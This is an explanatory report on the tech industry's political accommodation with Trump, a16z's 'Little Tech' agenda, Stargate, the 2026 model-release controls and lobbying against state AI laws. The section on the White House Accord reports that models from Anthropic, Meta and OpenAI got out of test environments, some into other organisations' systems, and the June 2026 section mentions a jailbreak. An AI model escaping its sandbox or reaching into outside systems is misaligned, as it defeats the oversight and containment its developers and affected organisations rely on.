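# Big Tech's accommodation with Trump and the "Little Tech" venture-capital right

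## The two camps and what each wanted from Trump

Two parts of the American technology industry came to terms with Donald Trump between 2024 and 2026. The first was a group of venture capitalists, investors who buy stakes in young companies and profit when those companies go public or are sold. Its best-known members, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), endorsed Trump in July 2024 on behalf of start-ups, which they called "Little Tech". The second was Big Tech, the largest established technology companies, here mainly Meta, Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft. Most of these companies reconciled with Trump only after he had won the election.

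On AI, both camps ended up asking Washington for preemption, which is federal law overriding state law. Some of their money went into super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described super PACs backed by OpenAI and a16z that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put the combined spending of crypto and AI super PACs on the 2026 midterms at $250 million. This alliance would have looked odd in July 2024, because a16z's stated reason for entering politics was a complaint about large incumbents.

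### The Little Tech Agenda

Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote the first widely used graphical web browser, and his partner Ben Horowitz published that complaint on July 5, 2024, in *The Little Tech Agenda*. It defined Little Tech as "tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents" and called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to it. They presented themselves as single-issue and non-partisan, saying their firm, a16z, would support politicians who supported start-ups and oppose those who did not.

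Andreessen and Horowitz argued that a new company starts from scratch, while its established rivals have the brand, the customers, the money and influence over government. Once a company is dominant, they said, it seeks "regulatory capture", by which they meant laws and regulations that keep newcomers out. (Economists usually use the term more narrowly, for an agency that has come to serve the industry it regulates.) They argued that this leads to monopolies and cartels, then slow productivity growth, then a politics in which one group can gain only at another's expense.

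Their evidence is thin. Productivity growth is indeed lower than it was before the 1970s, but economists have proposed many causes for that, and the essay does not separate the effect of capture from the rest. Its examples of captured industries are health care, education and housing, and it names no Big Tech company.

The specific grievances were all against the federal government:

- Agencies had used investigations, prosecutions and threats against blockchain companies (blockchain is the shared-ledger technology under cryptocurrencies), and were starting to do the same to AI.
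- Regulators were pressing banks to drop start-ups and founders they disliked.
- Defence and intelligence buyers favoured big incumbents.
- Regulators were blocking large companies from buying start-ups.
- The Biden administration had proposed a tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets that the owner has not sold. Andreessen and Horowitz wrote that it would "absolutely kill" start-ups and venture capital.

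They also wanted factories organised around automation and AI, new weapons companies, nuclear power, more visas for skilled immigrants, and government help for American technology firms against China and the European Union.

The complaint about acquisitions conflicts with the others. A venture fund often gets its money back when a bigger company buys the start-up, and the most likely buyers are the incumbents that the essay warns about. So a16z wanted to keep Big Tech from writing the rules but still let it buy start-ups. The essay does not mention state law, over which the two camps would later join forces.

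### Why Andreessen and Horowitz chose Trump

On July 16, eleven days after the non-partisan essay, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) endorsed Trump in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast episode comparing the candidates' policies on start-ups. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said. The same day, *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that both men intended to donate a significant amount to Trump's campaign, citing a person familiar with their plans.

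Christiaan Hetzner of Fortune summarised the episode the next day. The pair gave three main reasons, the first of which was tax. Biden's Treasury had proposed a 25% levy that would reach unrealised gains for people worth more than $100 million, and Andreessen called it "the final straw". He objected that founders would owe money they did not have. If a funding round raised the paper value of a founder's shares from $100 million to $300 million, the founder would owe a quarter of the gain, $50 million, and would have to sell part of the company to pay it. Andreessen thought that few people would start companies on those terms when they could draw a salary at Google, and that venture capital would end.

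The proposal, as the Treasury described it, addressed much of this. Taxpayers with less than a fifth of their wealth in tradeable assets could leave their private shares out of the yearly calculation and pay a deferral charge when they eventually sold. Most founders rich only on paper would probably have qualified. Andreessen also worried that the threshold would fall and the rate would rise over time. That is harder to dismiss, but it is a guess about what later Congresses would do.

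AI was the second issue. In October 2023 Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to notify the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of safety tests. Andreessen said that it would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies able to comply. This exaggerates what the order did, since it required reports rather than licences, and its threshold was so high that the duty fell on the largest developers first. The claim is more plausible as a forecast, because reporting can grow into licensing and the order also told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Start-ups that cannot afford to train a large model build on these, so restricting their publication would have hurt small companies badly.

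Andreessen also said officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had once classified nuclear physics. This account rests on his recollection of a private meeting, but he clearly took the threat seriously and spoke of linear algebra becoming a state secret. The Republicans' 2024 platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Andreessen took this as a sign that Trump understood the race with China. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

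The third reason was crypto, in which a16z had invested heavily. Andreessen and Horowitz accused Biden's securities regulator of going outside the law to crush the industry through case-by-case enforcement, and they objected to his veto of a measure that would have made it easier for banks to hold clients' crypto. Hetzner noted that they had left out the fraud at the exchange FTX, which had brought on much of the scrutiny, and venture firms' part in the run on Silicon Valley Bank. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot with Donald Trump* said more bluntly that the two men's portfolio had done badly once regulators began to ask whether crypto products were scams or unregistered securities.

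The critics are right that all three reasons affected a16z's own returns, though Horowitz was open about this. The first thing he said was at stake was "the future of our business". AI was only one of the three grievances, and Andreessen said tax was the one that decided him, so the episode does not support the common claim that the venture capitalists backed Trump because of AI.

Both men had previously supported Democrats. Clark, in *The 'Little Tech Agenda' Becomes a Manifesto for Trump 2.0*, recalled at the turn of 2025 that Andreessen had supported Democratic presidential candidates from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton, and that Horowitz and his wife had backed Kamala Harris throughout her career. After Harris replaced Biden as the nominee, Horowitz said the couple had donated to her campaign too, but he did not withdraw the firm's support for Trump.

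### From endorsement to office

On July 17, 2024, the investor David Sacks posted a list of seventeen Trump supporters in technology and finance, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and the Winklevoss twins, and wrote "Come on in, the water's warm". The tech right consists of the investors and founders who backed Trump in 2024 and want AI built fast with little regulation. Its members never represented all of venture capital, and a rival group organised as VCs for Kamala.

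After the election, the tech right had people inside the transition. Andreessen spent about half his time on it for several weeks, according to Clark, working on crypto rules, the Federal Trade Commission and defence contracting. Clark recommended *The Little Tech Agenda* as a better guide to the coming administration than anything Trump had said. That was a reasonable prediction for crypto and AI, but not for immigration. Trump praised visas for skilled workers in December 2024, but in September 2025 he put a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the main one, the H-1B.

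The camp also set up a lobby, the American Innovators Network, whose launch Axios reported on April 2, 2025. Its founders were a16z, Y Combinator (an accelerator that takes small stakes in large numbers of very young companies) and several AI companies, including Anyscale and Sourcegraph. Vanessa Day, once an adviser to the Republican House speaker Paul Ryan, became executive director, and the group planned to lobby in the states as well as in Washington. Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, said that "six or so huge companies" could not dictate policy. In an earlier job at Yelp, he had spent years pushing for antitrust action against Google, a cause missing from a16z's agenda. "Little Tech" therefore included, from the start, both people who wanted to curb the incumbents' power and people who mainly wanted less regulation.

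Sacks gained the most direct influence over policy. He was a partner in Craft Ventures, which he co-founded in 2017, and he had co-hosted a San Francisco fundraiser for Trump and spoken on the opening night of the Republican convention. Trump named him White House AI and crypto czar on December 5, 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). His firm had invested in the fields he oversaw. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, lists among Craft's investments the defence contractor Anduril, the AI coding company Replit and the crypto platform BitGo, which Craft exited in 2026.

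Sacks served as a special government employee, which limited him to 130 days of work in any twelve months. Because the cap counts only days worked, he could stay in the post for more than a year. He stepped down on March 26, 2026, Nandita Bose of Reuters reported, after presiding over a loosening of Biden-era limits on AI chip shipments to China.

Sacks moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which he co-chairs with Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The council can only make recommendations. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists its first thirteen members, who included one university scientist and many technology executives, among them Andreessen and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. By September 2026, Rozen was calling Sacks an "outside tech adviser" in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’* (2026).

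In October 2026 Trump made Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, the new AI czar, in charge of a planned "Super Intelligence Force" that is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to Duster (2026), in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. The venture camp still has access to Trump through Sacks, but it no longer has one of its own running AI policy inside the White House.

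### The large firms at the end of 2024

Big Tech published no manifesto, so what it wanted from Trump has to be inferred from its reasons to fear him. Meta had the most to fear. Facebook suspended Trump's account the day after his supporters stormed the Capitol on January 6, 2021, and kept him off for two years. Trump sued the company over the suspension, and also sued Twitter and Google's YouTube. He also resented the roughly $400 million that Zuckerberg and his wife had given to help run the 2020 election. In *Save America*, a picture book published in September 2024, he wrote that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he did anything illegal in that year's election.

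The other companies had less personal reasons to worry. Federal antitrust suits were pending against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple. The government had filed the Meta case and the first Google case during Trump's first term, so a Republican victory did not guarantee the companies relief. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, was a former venture capitalist, and his hostility to Big Tech had cheered some start-up founders. Trump had threatened one Big Tech chief executive with prison, and his election in November 2024 meant he would soon control the agencies suing the four companies.

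OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has features of both Big Tech and Little Tech. It began in 2015 as a non-profit start-up, with Musk among its founders and Sam Altman, who was then running Y Combinator, as co-chair. a16z owns shares in it. That history makes it the kind of company Little Tech is supposed to produce. By late 2024, though, investors valued it at $157 billion and Microsoft had put in around $13 billion. Altman had also told the Senate in 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models, which is close to the cartel that Andreessen feared. OpenAI's political position was unusual too, because Musk was suing it while spending more than anyone else to elect Trump. When Trump filled his science council in March 2026, he left off both Altman and Musk (Fortune, 2026). Since OpenAI now has an incumbent's interests, this report groups it with the Big Tech companies that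 build AI and calls them the large AI firms.

Timing is the most useful way to distinguish the camps. The venture camp chose Trump before the election, and most of the large firms adjusted to him after it. Some cases fit less neatly, since Musk ran very large companies and chose early, while Zuckerberg spoke admiringly of Trump in the summer of 2024 but endorsed nobody. Still, Andreessen and Horowitz had put their demands in writing and taken a side while Trump could still lose. Zuckerberg announced his changes at Meta in January 2025, nine weeks after the vote. In this report, "accommodation" refers to moves of this second kind, in which a company adjusts its policies, appointments, donations and public manner to suit the Trump administration, whatever its motive.

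## How the large AI firms made peace with Trump, and what they got

The large AI firms gave Trump money and a lot of praise, appointed people he liked to senior posts and changed their own rules. They got access to him, help abroad and mostly friendly policy at home. Neither side published any terms, so the case for calling this an exchange is based on dates, sums and what the participants said. Meta is the best-documented example.

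### Meta's nine weeks

Meta did most of what it did for Trump between late November 2024 and the end of January 2025:

- **November 27:** Zuckerberg dined with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club.
- **December:** Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. It had given nothing to the funds of 2017 or 2021.
- **January 2:** Joel Kaplan, a Republican who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, replaced Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, as head of global policy.
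- **January 6:** Dana White, head of the Ultimate Fighting Championship and a longtime Trump supporter, joined the board.
- **January 7:** Zuckerberg announced the end of fact-checking in the United States.
- **January 10:** Meta told staff that it was closing its main diversity programmes.
- **January 29:** Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspension from Facebook.

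The January 7 announcement changed the most for users. Since 2016 Meta had paid outside organisations to check claims on its platforms, and Zuckerberg now called these fact-checkers "too politically biased". He replaced them with notes written and rated by users, a system Musk had championed at X. Huo, Bond and Allyn (2025) reported in *Meta says it will end fact checking as Silicon Valley prepares for Trump* that he also cut back automated enforcement, loosened the rules on immigration and gender, and moved the US moderation team from California to Texas. They added that researchers lack the data to prove platform-wide bias.

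Meta settled even though it had a good chance of winning. Trump argued that Facebook had violated his right to free speech, but the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, and in 2022 a federal judge had dismissed his very similar suit against Twitter. Meta paid $22 million of the settlement into a fund for Trump's presidential library. According to the Wall Street Journal, Trump had raised the suit at the Mar-a-Lago dinner and indicated that Zuckerberg would have to resolve it before Trump brought him "into the tent". X settled for about $10 million in February. YouTube settled for $24.5 million in September, and most of that money went towards the ballroom Trump was building at the White House.

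### The inauguration and what followed

On January 20, 2025, Zuckerberg, Musk, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and Google's Sundar Pichai sat in front of Trump's cabinet nominees at the inauguration. Apple's Tim Cook and OpenAI's Altman also attended. Public Citizen, a consumer group hostile to the industry, used federal filings and Politico's reporting to match guests with donations in *Big Tech Embraces Trump*. The report lists $1 million beside each of these six names. Some of the money came from the companies and some, including Cook's and Altman's, from the executives themselves. Microsoft also gave $1 million.

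These were small sums. Meta made $62.4 billion in profit in 2024, so its gift equalled under nine minutes of profit. Public Citizen also estimates that Big Tech spent at least $653 million to win favour with Trump and Republicans, but it counts Musk's companies as Big Tech. Musk alone had spent more than $200 million supporting Trump's campaign, so the total is probably a poor guide to what the late converts paid.

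Some of the returns were worth far more than the gifts. In April 2025 Trump exempted phones and computers from his steepest tariffs, which spared Apple large import costs. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mostly on American technology firms, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August Cook promised that Apple would invest another $100 billion in the United States and gave Trump a plaque on a gold base. Trump said the same day that companies building in the United States would be exempt from a planned tariff on chips.

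Zuckerberg had asked for this kind of help on January 7, when he said he wanted to work with Trump "to push back on governments around the world". But Trump might have helped anyway, since he had fought a similar French tax in 2019, when he was on bad terms with most of these companies.

### Stargate

OpenAI particularly needed Trump's goodwill because Musk was suing it and had influence with Trump. On January 21, 2025, his first full day in office, Trump held an event at the White House to announce Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres for OpenAI. Altman, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investor SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle stood beside him.

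In *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI said the new company "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. OpenAI did not say how much each would contribute. SoftBank took charge of finance and OpenAI of operations, while Arm, Microsoft and Nvidia joined as technology partners. The $500 billion was a target, and the announcement did not show that even the first $100 billion had been secured.

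The government put no money into Stargate. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump promised executive orders to secure enough energy for the data centres, and in July he signed one to speed up federal permits. But work in Texas was already under way when he took office, and the project would probably have gone ahead in some form under any president. Altman's gain from the event was Trump's public backing.

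Musk attacked the plan within hours of its White House launch. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X, adding that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman, a rival of Musk's, said this was wrong and invited him to visit the Texas site. Musk had spent heavily on Trump's campaign, but Trump dismissed the objection, attributing it to Musk's dislike of one of the people in the deal.

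Altman changed his mind about Trump, or at least his tone. In 2016 he wrote that Trump "is irresponsible in the way dictators are" (Claypool, 2026). By December 2024 he said he was "eager to support" Trump's efforts on AI. Days before the inauguration, Tools for Humanity, a start-up Altman co-founded, gave $5 million to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc.

Musk's doubts were fair in January 2025, but a lot of money has come in since. By September 2025 the partners had announced five more sites. SoftBank (2025) put planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor) and investment at more than $400 billion over three years. Around then, two of the eight data centres planned at Abilene, Texas, were running.

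In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to back the first 4.25 gigawatts of an OpenAI campus in Ohio and put $1.5 billion into its developer, SoftBank's SB Energy, according to *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, and its guarantee probably means lenders were reluctant to rely on OpenAI's credit alone.

Other sites are being built. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes one where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. In November 2026 Texas approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for Stargate Frontier, a campus west of Fort Worth. Thomas (2026) noted in Cleanview, a newsletter on data centres and energy, that the previous permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs.

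Stargate is real and very large, but most of the published figures are for planned capacity, and it is hard to tell how much of the $500 billion anyone has spent. In July, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed a trade publication's view that the organisers still had to prove they could turn the plan into working infrastructure.

### The controls of June 2026

By spring 2026 the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, were good enough at finding software flaws to worry officials. The White House drafted an order for voluntary testing of models before release. Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, first indicated he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that the tests could become licensing in practice and that a later administration could make them compulsory, according to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026).

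Trump postponed the order. This is among the clearest cases of access changing a decision, but it was a venture investor who had the access, and the delay lasted less than two weeks. On June 2 Trump signed an order under which companies could give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told Fortune that they welcomed the order or considered it an important step.

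Ten days later, on June 12, the administration went much further. A Commerce Department directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the company's two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, said the order reportedly followed a tip from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards).

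Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same minor flaws. It had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but its complaint about procedure is stronger. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

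OpenAI's turn came two weeks later. Altman discussed its next model, GPT-5.6, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, as Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI released the model only to around 20 government-approved organisations. The company described the arrangement as voluntary but wrote that it should not become "the long-term default".

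That same day, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, with what it called a green light from the government.

OpenAI had courted Trump for eighteen months, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a "MAGA bogeyman", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Both companies still had models restricted. Good relations may be why OpenAI got a conversation and Anthropic got a letter. OpenAI's restrictions lasted 13 days and Anthropic's lasted 18. But Anthropic's models were already on sale and OpenAI's was not, which could account for much of the difference.

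*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at leading AI companies told Politico this ad hoc approach was more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. They have a point about predictability. Biden's order didn't require anyone to wait for approval before releasing a model, but in June 2026 two companies had to wait, with no published criteria and no appeal. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Andreessen had feared a cartel of approved companies under Biden, but Trump's approach came closer to licensing than Biden's order did.

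The administration faced a real security problem, and its controls lasted less than three weeks. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, nonetheless thought it had overreacted to risks it should have foreseen. By early August the White House had finished a framework for voluntary testing, but Gioino (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still attacking its "ad hoc approach".

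### The White House Accord

The large firms wanted predictable rules, and on September 29, 2026, they got some that they would mostly enforce themselves. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI) after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that their models had got out of test environments, in some cases into other organisations' systems. Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI.

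Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out what the Accord asks of companies that train and deploy the most capable models:

- They monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that it does not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
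- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. The auditors report to the company's own board, whereas under Biden's order companies had reported safety test results to the government. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to write standards. This resembles the rule-writing by incumbents that *The Little Tech Agenda* had warned about, except that voluntary standards do not bind start-ups.

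The text leaves room for later legislation. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

### After the midterms

Five weeks after the signing, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. AI super PACs had backed candidates from both parties, but the companies' leaders had done little in public to prepare for a Democratic victory. MIT Technology Review called this a costly miscalculation, in an article summarised by Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Tech Leaders Misread Politics by Backing Trump* (2026). It argued that most companies court both parties because their projects have to outlast any one administration. (The summary places Altman at the signing, but Brockman represented OpenAI there, and Altman gave a keynote at the company's developer conference that day.)

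The political risk soon became obvious. AFP's *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026) reported that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath. American shares lost $3.2 trillion on the Thursday after the Democrats swept the election. The Daily News' *Silicon Valley is losing its political power* (2026) attributed the fall in technology shares to the result, which had sharpened fears about AI spending, debt and opposition to data centres. In Texas, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised during her campaign to pause all data-centre permits, which could delay Stargate whatever Trump does.

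Within a week, some technology leaders were "plotting a dramatic shift in strategy", according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026). Staff at Meta and OpenAI had noticed how little their leaders were saying about the result. So far, the large firms' approach to Democrats has consisted mostly of reported intentions.

### Conviction, fear or bargaining

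Zuckerberg says he acted out of conviction. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Biden officials used to yell at Meta's staff to take down posts about Covid vaccines, and he presented the new rules as a return to free expression. Earlier statements give his account some support. He had called Trump's reaction to the July 2024 assassination attempt "badass" months before the election, and Facebook had long insisted it did not want to be an arbiter of truth. Altman wrote in January 2025 that watching Trump more carefully had changed his view of him.

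But a belief in free expression doesn't explain why Meta made an inaugural gift, appointed a new board member and paid $25 million to settle a weak lawsuit, or why it did all this within three months of an election. Zuckerberg's public politics have tended to follow whoever was in power. He registered as a Democrat in 2021, the year Biden took office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Once a Trump critic, Mark Zuckerberg pivots toward the president*.

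Fear is a better explanation for Meta. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison and would soon control the agencies suing his company. When a reporter asked on January 7 whether Zuckerberg was responding to those threats, Trump said "Probably", though he was only guessing at Zuckerberg's motives. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Huo and colleagues that Meta "clearly perceives a great deal of political risk". The Journal's account of the Mar-a-Lago dinner, if accurate, is better evidence than either remark, because it describes Trump setting a condition that Meta then met.

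Trump had not threatened OpenAI, so bargaining is a more natural explanation than fear for its accommodation with him. The company needed electricity, permits and some protection from Musk, and Stargate helped with all three. Bargaining was part of Meta's thinking too. In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that the new administration "will defend our values and interests abroad". Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, expected Meta and Amazon to seek a "sweetheart deal" over antitrust. Trump said of the executives, "They're not going to get anything from me." If Meta wanted a deal, it did not get one, since the commission took it to trial that April.

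Since Trump could both punish and reward these companies, it is hard to tell whether they were acting out of fear or bargaining. It will be easier to test whether they acted out of conviction. If Meta keeps its looser speech rules under a president who dislikes them, Zuckerberg's account will be more credible than it is now.

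## How both camps came to lobby against state AI laws

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, a statement of federal policy that it published that July. OpenAI, Meta and a16z all complained about state laws in their replies, but they wanted different remedies, and only OpenAI offered much in return.

### What each asked for in March 2025

OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership in which AI developers would deal with a single federal office and let it test their models (Lehane, 2025). In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, the most capable ones. Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, gave SB 1047 as an example of such rules. That California bill would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI had opposed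 it, and the governor vetoed it in September 2024.

OpenAI was offering less than it seemed to. Lehane said in an interview that the US AI Safety Institute could be the main point of contact (Bloomberg, republished in Insurance Journal, 2025), but OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test its models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that the administration was gutting the institute at the time. It is also unclear how much preemption OpenAI wanted. Lehane complained of 781 state AI bills, most of which had nothing to do with frontier security, yet the preemption he described covered only frontier rules. He conceded in a footnote that any preemption would need an act of Congress.

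a16z asked for more and offered nothing comparable. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI models, while states policed harmful conduct within their borders. Lawmakers, they argued, should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone. They also asked for a federal institute to give start-ups and researchers computing power and data. All the recent cutting-edge AI products, they wrote, had come from start-ups and none from Big Tech, a claim that depends on counting OpenAI as a start-up.

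Meta devoted most of its submission to arguing for open-weight models, like its own Llama, and against export controls on them, according to Platformer, which obtained the document. Meta also wanted an executive order declaring that training AI on copyrighted data is fair use. It warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Google was blunter, and asked the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development," TechTarget reported.

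OpenAI's version would mainly have helped the few companies that build frontier models. A start-up building an app on someone else's model would have gained little from it directly. a16z's version would have helped anyone who develops a model, including the large AI firms.

### Why large and small firms wanted the same rule

*Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025), which a16z published in February 2025, makes the start-up argument most fully. If every state writes its own rules for building AI models, a developer has to learn all of them and perhaps change its product for some. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers and can assign a few of them, along with some engineers, to compliance. A start-up may not have one full-time lawyer, and any engineer it assigns to compliance stops working on the product. Perault accepted that a patchwork of state laws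 is costly for large platforms too, but he thought they could manage, whereas the patchwork could "cripple Little Tech".

If he is right, a patchwork of state laws gives large firms an advantage over smaller rivals. The large firms still lobbied against it, probably because the strictest state proposals were aimed at them. A law on frontier models costs OpenAI or Google money even if it costs a start-up proportionally more. It also exposes them to lawsuits and could delay a release.

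The large firms gave other reasons. In *Inside the AI race*, an Axios interview that Meta sponsored, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said that states had introduced about 1,100 AI bills in 2025 and that companies would struggle to comply with such a patchwork. Lehane argued that state laws would help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

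Kaplan's number is a poor measure of the burden because most bills never become law. By August 2025, five states had passed significant AI-related laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The fifty sets of rules were a reasonable forecast, since California and New York were both working on frontier laws, but companies did not yet face anything like that.

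The start-up argument helped the large firms because voters and legislators have more sympathy for a start-up with no lawyer than for Google. The two camps also shared lobbyists. Google, Apple, Amazon and a16z all belong to Chamber of Progress, a trade group that campaigns against state AI rules.

### The moratorium and its removal

Perault had also mentioned a moratorium on state regulation while policymakers gathered evidence, an option he took from a bipartisan House task force. House Republicans put a moratorium into the 2025 budget bill. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. This went well beyond what OpenAI or a16z had asked for in March, because it covered many laws on how people use AI, such as rules for hiring software, as well as laws on how companies build it. The House passed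 the bill on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214.

The Senate's rules made the moratorium harder to keep. Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and the Byrd rule bars such bills from including provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore rewrote the moratorium so that, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explained, states would have to comply with it to receive funds from a federal broadband programme.

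Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried about the moratorium's effect on laws protecting children and musicians. She negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, gave up on it a day later, and proposed an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against it.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. The vote was still a bad defeat for the industry. Within weeks, 167 children's organisations were citing it to warn Congress against another attempt, Axios (2025) reported.

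### The administration acts alone

The administration then tried to use federal money to discourage state AI laws. Its Action Plan, published on July 23, proposed withholding AI-related funding from states with "burdensome AI regulations" while leaving them free to pass "prudent laws", as Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) reported. The plan did not define either phrase. Large incumbents were by then also lobbying against state AI laws, but Collin McCune of a16z welcomed the plan with the firm's usual argument that a patchwork of such laws would make it harder for start-ups to compete against "larger incumbents with deeper pockets".

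In late 2025 House Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Trump signed an executive order on December 11 instead. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most onerous and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. The first objection to state regulation in the text printed in the Federal Register (2025) is that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups", which was a16z's argument. Trump added a second objection, aimed at a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, that states were forcing companies to build ideological bias into models.

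The order could not do what the moratorium would have done, because a president cannot repeal a state law, as Lehane had conceded in his footnote. The administration could sue states, withhold grants from them or ask them to change their laws.

In April 2026 the White House was asking Republican state legislators to narrow their AI bills. Ken Yager, a Republican state senator in Tennessee, told a committee that he had cut parts of his bill after a call from the White House that morning, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). The bill ended up covering only chatbots, as did one in Nebraska. Such requests probably work best on Republican legislators, who have reason to listen to Trump. They would be much less effective in California or New York, where Democrats wrote the laws that the large AI firms objected to most.

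### Congress tries a bargain

The White House still wanted a statute. It sent Congress a legislative framework under which a single national standard would replace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", with some exceptions, The Decoder reported. By June 2026, officials were offering to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes in exchange for preemption, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium a year before, was leading the talks.

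The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years and, in exchange, required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing their models' risks. Chatbot laws and generally applicable laws would have survived, but three state laws on frontier developers might not have, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal: Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

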